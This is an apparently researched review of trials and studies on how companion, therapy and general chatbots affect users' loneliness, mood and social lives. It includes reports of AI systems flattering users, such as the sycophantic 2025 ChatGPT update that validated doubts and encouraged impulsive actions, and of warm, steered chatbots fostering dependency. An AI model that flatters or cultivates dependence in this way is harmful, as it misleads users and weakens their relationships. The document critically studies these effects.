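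The trial of first-year students can't rule out a lasting benefit as large as the 0.20 SD of momentary relief that De Freitas and colleagues found. In an earlier thesis on the same trial, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) called the chatbot's benefits "smaller" than those of a human peer, which is easier to defend than saying the chatbot had no benefit.

If a chatbot made one user in 20 lonelier by a full SD, none of these trials would detect it, because average loneliness would rise by only 0.05 SD. The volunteers also used chatbots for minutes a day because researchers asked them to, so the results provide little evidence about people who seek out a companion chatbot and talk to it for hours.

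### Why therapy chatbots are a separate case

The largest benefits in randomised trials come from chatbots built to treat mental health problems. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot they had trained on therapy dialogues written by experts. The trial included 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half used Therabot for four weeks, and the others went on a waiting list. Among people with depression, scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Four weeks later, scores were 7.9 and 4.2 points lower than at the start. Anxiety also improved more with Therabot.

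An extra drop of 3.5 points is enough to move many people from moderate to mild depression. But a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people on it know they are not getting the treatment and may put off looking for other help.

Chatbots look less effective when trials compare them with other forms of support. Jessica McFadyen and colleagues at the company Limbic gave about 540 adults either a generative AI app based on cognitive behavioural therapy or a digital workbook. People used the app more, but symptoms of anxiety and depression improved by similar amounts in both groups. In a 2025 trial, Liana Spytska compared a chatbot called Friend with a human therapist for 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones. Anxiety fell by 30% to 35% with the chatbot and by 45% to 50% with the therapist. Across 14 randomised trials of generative AI chatbots for mental health,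 with 6,314 participants, the average benefit was 0.30 standard deviations, and the confidence interval only just excluded zero.

Therabot's benefits may not carry over to ChatGPT or Replika, even if their language models are just as good. Therabot's users had symptoms that treatment could reduce, and the chatbot guided them through established techniques. Staff also monitored its messages and could step in if someone was at risk. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night may get sympathy without these techniques or monitoring, and may never be encouraged to face what they are avoiding.

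The therapy trials also mostly measured symptoms, so they can't show whether people who got better saw more of their friends or less.

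## Experiments that change how the chatbot behaves

Companies decide how warmly a chatbot greets users, how readily it agrees with them and how much it remembers about them. To test how choices like these affect users, researchers give every participant a chatbot and randomly assign them to versions that behave differently.

Comparing versions of the same chatbot avoids the need for a fair comparison activity, such as word games or texting a fellow student. Both groups spend the same time typing to a program, and nobody tells them how their version differs, so time taken from other activities and high expectations should affect both about equally. As Anna Gausen explains in the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, researchers can make controlled changes to a model and measure the effect on people. But if every version does the same amount of good or harm, the trial will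 find no difference between them.

### An adjustable push towards warmth

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a chatbot behaves more like a friend. The team, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks in spring 2025. About 90% finished, and dropout did not differ noticeably between groups. Another 1,506 people talked to the chatbot once and took a follow-up survey about a month later.

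Everyone used a version of Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta that anyone can download and modify. As such a model works out its next word, it represents the conversation so far as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a steering vector, another list of numbers. Adding it to the activations makes the model more relationship-seeking, and subtracting it makes the model less so:

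new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the strength of the push. At 0 the model behaves as usual. At +1 it jokes, expresses emotion, claims to have had its own experiences and shows a personal interest in the user. At −1 it is formal and distant. Each participant got one of five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), and the study mainly compared the two warm (positive) settings with the two cold (negative) ones.

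The researchers used steering instead of written instructions, which would have been simpler, because users can talk a chatbot out of following instructions. When simulated users asked the chatbot halfway through a conversation to change its manner, versions that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered versions shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

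The steering vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range than participants used. The trial therefore can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of flattery.

The team also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss emotional and personal topics and the other half to debate British government policy. Separately, a random half had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Memory had little effect on liking, attachment or health, although participants clearly noticed it.

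### Liking the chatbot less but missing it more

Addiction researchers call the pleasure an experience gives "liking" and the drive to have it again "wanting". To see whether the two diverged, Kirk and colleagues asked participants after every conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. Once a week, they also asked participants how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. The researchers treated this sadness as a sign of wanting.

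| Rating, out of 100 | Average difference, warm minus cold | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Warm versions' lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) | No clear change in the difference |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for warm ones |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for warm ones |
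| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

The warm versions' ratings for being engaging fell slightly, by 0.17 points per conversation, or about three points over the month. The cold, formal versions' ratings rose by 0.19 points per conversation, so slightly more than half of the change in the gap came from people growing to like them.

The rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect the approaching end more than a steadily growing bond. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that excitement also fades in healthy human relationships while attachment deepens. But they think this case is different because participants felt less understood as the weeks passed, whereas people in a deepening friendship should feel more understood.

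Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of about 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. The researchers compare this to the discomfort people feel around robots that look almost human. They also used software to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on relationship-seeking. Scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the typical 2025 model matched a setting of 0.28. If the trend continued, later models may have come closer to the most appealing setting.

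### One extra person in 23

Kirk and colleagues fitted one trend line to each person's liking for the chatbot and another to their sadness at parting from it, then sorted people by whether each line rose or fell. They did this because an average can't show whether the people who came to like the chatbot less were the same people who came to want it more.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
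| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers call falling liking with rising wanting "decoupled dependency". They estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person would show this pattern. The figure comes from a standard calculation in medicine, the number needed to harm:

1 ÷ (share with the pattern in the warm group − share in the cold group) = 23

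The two shares therefore differ by about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the published odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25% of people with a warm chatbot showed the pattern, compared with 21% with a cold one. Most of the people who showed it with a warm chatbot would probably have shown it with a cold one too, and the result doesn't mean that a warm chatbot makes one user in 23 dependent.

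The researchers also estimated one extra case for every 23 people who had emotional conversations rather than political ones. They estimated one extra case for every 11 people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional conversations, compared with people who had neither. That combination is closer to how people use companion chatbots.

The definition is loose because it depends only on the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point counts as much as someone who became miserable. The statistical method also pulls uncertain individual trends towards the group's average. Because average sadness was rising, some people who didn't become sadder were probably put in the "wanting rose" column. The researchers also tested only for an increase in the pattern. If they had tested for a change in either direction, the comparison of warm and cold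 versions would have been right at the usual threshold for significance.

Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting, since people can be sorry that a good holiday is over without craving another. For a behavioural measure, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, but 44% chose to do it, and they had reported much more sadness at parting than those who left at once.

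The goodbye test only partly supports the dependency account. Farewells were most common when the chatbot was moderately warm, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, and the warm and cold groups didn't clearly differ overall. People had about twice the odds of saying goodbye after a month as after a single session, but the researchers had not randomly assigned them to the long or the short study. Some farewells may also have been ordinary politeness.

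### No gain in health from a warmer chatbot

Participants completed questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social ties before and after the four weeks. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10).

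These intervals are much narrower than the margin of 0.31 SD in the trial that compared Replika with word games. Warmth is therefore unlikely to have changed emotional health by as much as the 0.09 SD that people gained from leaving Facebook. But the result applies only to warmth, and because everyone in the comparison used a chatbot every weekday, we can't tell from it whether a month without one would have been better or worse.

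Warm versions did improve people's mood slightly more immediately after a conversation, by 2.5 points, but this advantage also shrank over the month. Like the 15-minute chats that De Freitas and colleagues tested, they improved people's mood briefly but did not lead to lasting improvement.

The topic of conversation made a small difference. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who discussed politics (−0.11 to −0.01). In a line of 100 people ranked by emotional health, that would move the middle person down about two places.

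Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had used the chatbot only once, to find out whether emotional conversations did harm or political ones did good. The emotional group was no different from the people who had used it once, while the political group was 0.09 SD better off. The researchers suggest that people who had emotional conversations could have spent the time on something better for them.

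This explanation is tentative because it again compares two studies without random assignment between them. The published confidence interval for the political group's gain, 0.08 to 0.25, also isn't centred on 0.09, so one of those figures is probably wrong. Another possible cause is the daily survey. People in the emotional group rated their mood before and after each conversation, whereas people in the political group rated their views on policy. Monitoring their feelings for weeks might slightly lower some people's mood.

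### Flattery and satisfaction with other people

In early 2026, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues isolated sycophancy in five studies with a total of 3,075 American participants. They instructed one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to be sycophantic. For a neutral version, they gave the model no instructions about whether to agree with users, then removed validating language from its replies.

The first three studies looked at what people get from flattery. In the first, people said that care, reassurance and recognition of their strengths mattered more when they came from someone close than from an AI. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two versions. They rated the sycophantic version much higher for emotional support (by 0.54 SD) and for boosting their self-esteem (by 0.73 SD), but no higher for useful information.

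In the third experiment, 592 people had a similar conversation and then thought about raising the same matter with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to be understood (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (0.26 SD). This is direct evidence that chatbots can displace conversations with people by meeting the need for them, rather than by taking up time. But participants reported only what they expected, and nobody checked whether they later had the conversation.

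The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. The researchers assigned them to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their reasoning, or no AI. The chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal matters.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. This gap (0.20 SD) is equivalent to about one person in five answering a point lower. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people. Participants still preferred friends and family to the chatbot for personal advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker in the sycophantic group.

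A likely explanation is that the chatbot raised people's standards. On average, people in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot, while in the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13. People with a smaller gap tended to be less satisfied with their social lives, but the researchers did not randomise this gap, so something else may explain the link. They also considered whether flattery made people think worse of those they were in conflict with, but in a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more.

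The group without AI can't show whether people would have been more satisfied with their social lives without a chatbot, because it completed only the first and last surveys. The researchers tracked social satisfaction and time with others in surveys during the three weeks. The reported gap of 0.19 points is between sycophantic and neutral AI, so sycophantic AI may have lowered satisfaction or neutral AI may have raised it. The neutral chatbot, stripped of validating language, is also more reserved than most people's usual assistant.

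In the fifth study, 500 people briefly tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Flattery may also affect how people treat one another. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Participants still preferred such chatbots, even when the advice was bad, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are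 suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

### From a few weeks of conversation to lasting harm

Kirk and colleagues call their results early signals that AI could create self-reinforcing demand. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human relationships may gradually start to seem inadequate. Both predictions are plausible, but they go well beyond the evidence, which is a difference of a few points over three or four weeks.

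The effects would have to grow for the harm to become serious. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the shift towards asking AI for advice appeared early and then persisted, which suggests that it doesn't build up week by week. Participants felt more understood by the chatbot over time, but so did those in the neutral group. Three weeks is too short to show whether either trend would continue, level off or reverse.

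The conversations were also unusual, because Ibrahim's team chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where unconditional support could do harm. Most people use AI for more practical things, so they would get much less of this support. But someone who confides in a companion chatbot for two hours a night spends more time with it in one evening than Kirk's participants spent with theirs in two weeks.

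Both trials recruited from the general population, and their averages could hide people who fared much worse. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for larger effects among people with weaker social ties and didn't find them. But neither team set out to study people in crisis, so the trials provide little evidence about the severe cases that have led to lawsuits.

These experiments provide the weakest evidence about behaviour. People who used sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their social interactions but spent as much time with others as before. Kirk and colleagues measured how much people wanted the chatbot mainly by asking about sadness and future intentions, and people often don't do what they say they will. A better test would let participants pay to keep the chatbot after the trial, and record how much they used it and how often they saw friends.

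Ibrahim and colleagues reply that small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use a product. That is true if the effects last. So far, there is reasonable evidence that people who use a flattering chatbot for a few weeks find other people slightly less satisfying than users of a neutral chatbot do, but no evidence that they then withdraw from others.

### Training on instant preferences

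Kirk and colleagues argue that developers who rely on first impressions when training chatbots will overestimate how much people value warmth. In the four-week trial, warm versions were 11 points more engaging in the first conversation but only four points more engaging in the twentieth. After a model has learned to produce fluent text, developers commonly show people two replies to the same message and train the model to produce the kind they prefer. This is called preference training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters usually judge a single reply or a short exchange, so their choices reflect first impressions.

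*Position* (2026), an essay calling for language models that promote well-being, similarly argues that ratings from a single session reward immediate comfort, even when a user would benefit more from disagreement or uncertainty. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a mechanism by which flaws in human feedback train a model to favor agreement over accuracy.

The clearest public example is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it. Within days the company withdrew the update because the model was flattering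 people, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Other evidence suggests that human preferences explain only part of the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings. In one, users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models, preferred the more agreeable reply in 28% of votes and the less agreeable one in 20%. In the rest, the two replies were equally agreeable. Across the three collections, the preference for agreeable replies was weak and appeared mainly where agreement was often appropriate, for example because the user was right.

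The collections differed in how much raters favored inappropriate agreement. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable reply won 23 percentage points more often than it lost. For such claims, the margin was only three points in a collection of crowdworkers' ratings, and slightly negative in a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values. What a model learns may therefore depend heavily on whom developers ask for ratings, and how. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points when 14 models were given a profile of the user just before a question, so some sycophancy arises after training.

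Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and examples of good replies. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example replies, so the small models may have picked up sycophancy that originally came from human preferences.

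Collecting ratings over a longer period would help, but it wouldn't remove the incentive. Even in the twentieth conversation, Kirk's participants found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, though the warm versions had no measurable benefit for their health. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* describes the same conflict, in which the feature that harms users also keeps them engaged. A company that trained its chatbot on a month of satisfaction scores, without also asking users about their friends, could still end up with one that leaves people less happy with those friends.

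## Experiments that take AI assistants away

Taking AI away from people who already use it is a more direct test of its effects than giving everyone a chatbot, which can't show how people would fare without one. According to *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), Dora Zhao of Stanford University and her team chose this design because AI assistants were already common and many earlier trials had studied people who were just starting to use them. Their results, published in November 2026, are the best evidence so far that practical use of AI makes people lonelier, but the effect is small and only just statistically significant.

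### Two weeks without AI

The researchers screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. To qualify, people had to have ChatGPT as their main assistant, use it for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, browse mainly with Chrome, and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Of the 625 who took part, 84.4% used ChatGPT most often for productivity.

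The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day, balancing the groups by how heavily and how long they had used ChatGPT. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each participant's ChatGPT account for new messages, including any sent from a phone.

Participants completed full surveys before the break, halfway through and at the end, with two shorter surveys in between. On 11 other days they reported their mood, how many people they had interacted with, and how long they had spent socialising and working. The table shows how the two-week group changed compared with the one-day group, in standard deviations (SDs).

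| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes (p = 0.028) |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes (p = 0.015) |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes (p = 0.019) |
| Number of social interactions, from daily reports | +0.15 | Yes (p = 0.007) |
| Time spent socialising, from daily reports | +0.13 | No (p = 0.077) |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No (p = 0.053) |
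| Time spent working, from daily reports | −0.05 | No (p = 0.576) |

A fall of 0.10 SD is about one point on the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect could be anywhere from near zero to almost twice the estimate.

According to the abstract, the break significantly increased the time people spent socialising. The average difference in that time over the two weeks wasn't significant, but the differences in both time and number of interactions grew significantly as the break went on. This growth is hard to explain as a burst of enthusiasm in the first few days.

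Mood and general well-being did not clearly change. People who gave up Facebook for four weeks showed the opposite pattern. Their mood improved, but their loneliness did not clearly change.

Zhao and colleagues found no sign that people worked longer or socialised less without AI, as they should if AI frees up time for friends. However, The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* points out that the experiment did not establish whether the quality or quantity of people's work changed. Participants may have got less done in the same hours, or put off difficult jobs until they could use AI again.

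Even when AI saves time, people don't necessarily spend it with friends. *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, an account of research on households' web browsing, links ChatGPT use to more leisure browsing, possibly because people finish chores sooner and spend some of the saved time online.

### Asking a person instead of a chatbot

At the end of the break, people in the two-week group described in their own words how their social interactions had changed. The researchers used a language model to sort the answers. People reported better interactions in 41.5% of the answers, little or no change in 42.3%, and worse or mixed interactions in 8.8%.

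In 7.7% of the answers, people said they had turned to others for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues, and such requests can turn into longer conversations.

The people who mentioned such exchanges can't account for the whole fall in loneliness. For 7.7% of the group to lower the average by 0.10 SD on their own, they would have had to become 1.3 SD less lonely on average, or about 13 points on the UCLA scale. Others may have asked for help without thinking it worth mentioning.

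Participants also said they had sought more interaction, for example by spending longer in conversations (18.8% of answers), had more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices (9.2%), and felt more present or genuine with people (8.5%). Giving up any absorbing app might reduce distractions, so part of the benefit may not be specific to AI.

The researchers also tested whether changes in people's social lives after one week helped explain how lonely they were at the end. They estimated that more time socialising accounted for a 0.025 SD fall in loneliness, and greater satisfaction with social interactions for a 0.054 SD fall. This analysis was exploratory, and something else, such as an easy week at work, could have made people both more sociable and less lonely.

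People may be reluctant to ask one another for help even when they can't ask a chatbot. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, had ten frequent users in South Korea go without language models for four working days, keep a diary and then give an interview. Participants assumed others would find their questions tiresome. One feared looking like a "finger prince" or "finger princess", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions instead of looking up easy answers. Still, the break pushed some participants to ask for help, and two found people more helpful than AI. Another thought people would discuss things more if the break lasted a year.

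These accounts support the idea that AI replaces requests for help, but the study had no comparison group and did not measure loneliness. Most participants were students, and the researchers selected people who depended heavily on AI for practical tasks. One participant said they put off tasks until the study ended. If Zhao's participants did the same, a short break from AI would have disrupted their work less than a permanent one.

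Zhao and colleagues found no relationship between daily hours of use and the fall in loneliness (p = 0.965). If AI displaced social contact mainly by taking up time, the heaviest users should have benefited most from the break. Loneliness fell more among people with older accounts (p = 0.021), which the researchers suggest is because AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over time. This pattern would make sense if the effect depends on which questions people have stopped asking one another.

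This pattern is only suggestive, though. The estimate for daily hours has a margin of error of about 0.09 SD, almost as large as the average effect of the break, so the experiment could have missed a real difference between heavy and light users. Participants also estimated their own hours, and those who opened accounts early may differ from later users in their jobs or personalities.

### How far the result can be trusted

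Participants knew how long they had to give up AI and reported their own loneliness and social contact. Some may have guessed that the researchers expected a break to do them good. Zhao and colleagues gave the comparison group a one-day break partly to make the aim harder to guess. Mood didn't improve, which is also reassuring, because people trying to please the researchers would probably have said they felt better in general. But some may have read about AI and loneliness and expected their loneliness in particular to change.

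People in the two-week group also earned $80 if they kept to the rules, while those in the one-day group earned $5.71. The daily rate was the same, but an extra $74 could pay for a few evenings out with friends. The experiment had no group that received $80 without giving up AI for two weeks, so it can't rule out that the money affected the results.

The larger bonus may also explain the uneven dropout (85.9% of the two-week group finished, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group). If both groups had kept the same share of people, about 37 more of the one-day group would have finished. To explain the whole difference in loneliness, those 37 would have had to score about 0.74 SD better on loneliness than the rest of their group, which is unlikely. But if they had scored just 0.1 SD better, including them could have made the difference statistically insignificant.

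Zhao and colleagues used a method that includes the answers people gave before they dropped out. They also ran a check that gave more weight to people who finished the study but resembled those who dropped out, and its estimates were similar in size and direction.

The researchers had recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times the size of the one they found. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise, but the estimated effect on loneliness still had to be about 0.09 SD or more to be significant. If the true effect is 0.05 SD, the result would usually not have been significant, and any significant estimate would have been too large. A larger replication may therefore find a smaller effect.

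The statistical evidence is also weaker than the p-value of 0.028 suggests, because the researchers registered separate predictions about loneliness and mood but did not adjust for testing both. A simple adjustment would double the p-value to 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. That adjustment may be too strict, because the researchers had also predicted the direction of each effect.

They also departed from their registered plan, which was to compare the first and last surveys. Their main analysis used all five surveys and adjusted for demographic characteristics. They report similar results without that adjustment and in the check for dropout, which was closer to the original plan.

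The experiment included only people who had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. According to the working paper *What is Generative AI Worth?*, the median American adult would have given up chatbots for a month for $11.40 in March 2026, but the average was $124.50 because some people wanted far more. Regular users probably want more than the typical adult, so the experiment may have left out many of the people who rely on AI most. They might gain less from a break if they rely on it for work, or become lonelier if they rely on it for comfort.

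The researchers could only partly monitor AI use on other devices. The extension could detect ChatGPT messages sent from a phone if the person used the same account, but not questions to Claude or Gemini, so the researchers relied on participants to report those. Among people who finished, 81.4% of the two-week group and 91.6% of the one-day group kept fully to the rules, as far as the researchers could tell. The main analysis also included people who broke the rules. Hidden use in the two-week group would probably make the effect of giving up AI look smaller than it is.

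OpenAI helped pay the participants through a research grant. The researchers say they decided to study ChatGPT before they received the money, and that OpenAI had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. The company probably would not have wanted a finding that people are less lonely without ChatGPT.

### Two weeks after people could use AI again

Two weeks after the break ended, 442 participants answered another survey. Loneliness was 0.16 SD lower in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.016). This difference was larger than the one during the break, but the margins of error overlap, so the effect may not have grown. People in the two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives (both by 0.18 SD), although neither difference had been significant when the break ended. Mood and general well-being still did not clearly differ between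 the groups.

The effect may have lasted because people kept using AI less. The two-week group reported spending 0.43 SD less time on it than the one-day group. The research institute Brookings (2026) describes a similar pattern in a social media experiment, in which people paid to cut their use continued to use it less after the payments stopped. Alternatively, someone who got back in touch with a friend during the break may have stayed in touch, however much they used ChatGPT afterwards.

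Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, those in the two-week group spent about 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT over the two weeks than before the break, or about five minutes a day less. The records showed no significant difference between the groups. They covered fewer people and varied a lot, so they don't prove that participants exaggerated how much they had cut down. But if people exaggerated that, they may also have exaggerated how much less lonely they felt.

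### Why adding AI and removing it can give different results

Short trials can misjudge how much ChatGPT changes a person's social life over several years. Suppose a man phones his sister four times a week before he has ChatGPT, and his calls gradually fall to one a week over the next two years. A trial that gave him ChatGPT for a month might detect only the first missed call. If researchers took ChatGPT away for two weeks after those two years, he might phone her only twice a week, because she would be used to hearing from him less and might have made other plans. Both trials would underestimate the full change. A short break can also overestimate it, if people make a special effort to see friends because they know the break will soon end.

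In experiments by Liu and colleagues, described by the technology news site The Decoder, people who had used AI to solve problems and then lost it answered fewer questions correctly and skipped more than people who had worked without it throughout. One explanation is that AI changes how hard people expect a task to feel. Similarly, someone who is used to asking a chatbot might find it more trouble to ask a colleague for help.

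Studies of programmers can give different results depending on whether they introduce AI or take it away. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a field experiment in which developers who used an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks. It also describes a study of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, which found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of programmers' work, and an improvement among less experienced ones. The ban was short and Italian programmers could still use other AI tools, so the results don't contradict each other.

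Losing AI can also be upsetting in itself. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* warns that people who suddenly lose an AI mental health service may grieve for it or show signs of withdrawal. Feeling worse during a two-week break for this reason wouldn't show that the service had been good for someone in the long run.

An experiment that added AI also found harm, but it tested a different kind of use. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned people to have daily personal conversations with AI for 28 days or to carry on as usual. According to Fortune, those who had the conversations enjoyed them but became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the comparison group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Louis Fréget suggested that some conversations may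 reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, which could make people less inclined to go out.

This trial and the deactivation experiment probably measure different effects. Fréget's participants talked about personal matters because researchers asked them to, while Zhao's mostly gave up practical help they had chosen for themselves. Adding a chatbot also doesn't always increase loneliness. In the trial by Li and colleagues, students who texted a supportive chatbot ended up about as lonely as those who kept a journal.

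Which of the two designs is better depends on the decision it is meant to inform. Someone wondering whether to give up ChatGPT after three years can learn more from an experiment that takes it away. A school deciding whether to give AI to pupils who have never used it needs an experiment that introduces it, preferably for much longer than a month.

The University of Calgary study *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* takes the same people through four phases over about two weeks: normal AI use, a block they can bypass, a full block, and a return to normal use. The researchers have finished recruiting. They plan to examine thinking, productivity, stress, fatigue and daily habits, but they don't mention loneliness in their announcement.

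## What online posts show when people start using a companion chatbot or lose it

Trials recruit people who agree to start or stop using a chatbot for a few weeks. Reddit, a discussion site where most people write under pseudonyms, has years of posts from people who started using companion chatbots on their own, and from people whose companions were altered or withdrawn by the company. These posts cover longer periods and stronger attachments than the trials, but researchers have to infer how users felt from what those users chose to write in public.

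### Replika users before and after their first post

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, identified 3,451 Reddit users who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep". They collected everything these people posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post or comment in a Replika community. Software then estimated what share of each person's posts expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts.

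The researchers did the same for three comparison groups. The first group posted about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and their posts show whether any change comes with using chatbots in general. The second posted about voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. Like companion chatbot users, they are interested in talking gadgets, but they mostly use them for timers and music. The third posted about films or cute animals and never about AI, and their posts show how language on Reddit was changing regardless of AI use.

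To make the groups more alike, the researchers used each person's earlier posts to estimate how likely they were to use Replika, then compared people with similar estimates. This left 1,984 Replika users. The researchers excluded the rest because they had too few close matches, so the results may leave out some of the most distinctive users.

The table shows how the language of Replika users changed relative to each group.

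| Language | Users of other chatbots | Users of voice assistants | People who didn't mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +91% | +106% | +63% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +52% | +28% | +38% |
| Depression | +6% | −5% (no clear difference) | +15% |

The differences are small as a share of all posts. In a second analysis, which used difference-in-differences, they were about half a percentage point for loneliness, 0.6 to 1.4 points for suicidal thoughts and 1.3 to 1.8 points for depression. Depressive language did rise in this analysis relative to that of voice-assistant users, so the finding on depression depends on the method.

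If the published changes are proportional, as they appear to be, Replika users' expressions of loneliness rose by only about 3% rather than doubling, while they fell by 30% to 47% in the comparison groups. The large relative increase depends on assuming that Replika users would otherwise have had a similar fall. The finding on suicidal thoughts is more worrying because language expressing them rose by about 12% among Replika users themselves.

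Part of the difference may come from where people were posting. By definition, everyone in the Replika group began posting in a Replika community only after the start date. A man who never mentions his loneliness on a motorcycle forum might mention it in his first post about Replika, even if he has felt it for years. Someone who joins a ChatGPT community probably starts writing more about software, which lowers the share of their posts that sound lonely.

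### Why a first post is a poor stand-in for first use

Replika launched in 2017, so someone who first posted about it in 2023 could have been using it for years. Others may have posted before they started using it. One person in the community, for example, wrote about losing friends and being lonely, and asked whether Replika might help and was worth the money.

The timing of the sample makes this worse. Yuan and colleagues found their users through posts from January 2023 onwards, and Replika removed erotic role-play that February. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that posts in Replika communities rose from 93 a day before the change to 374 a day after. Some people probably wrote their first post that month to complain. For them, the study compares a "before" year that includes time with the companion to an "after" year that began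 when they lost part of it.

The comparison groups can't correct for this, because their chatbots and voice assistants didn't change in the same way at the same time. They also don't show how people who wanted company would have fared without a chatbot. Matching people on their earlier posts removes some differences in past distress, but it misses a bereavement or job loss that came just before someone downloaded the app and that they never mentioned online.

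### Comfort and withdrawal in interviews

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 American users of companion chatbots, recruited through Reddit and Facebook. Many found comfort in a listener that was available at any hour and didn't judge them, and one said it made them feel valued. A man whose girlfriend had died gave a chatbot a personality like hers. Another, whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, rehearsed with a character who resembled her and found this helped him organise his thoughts.

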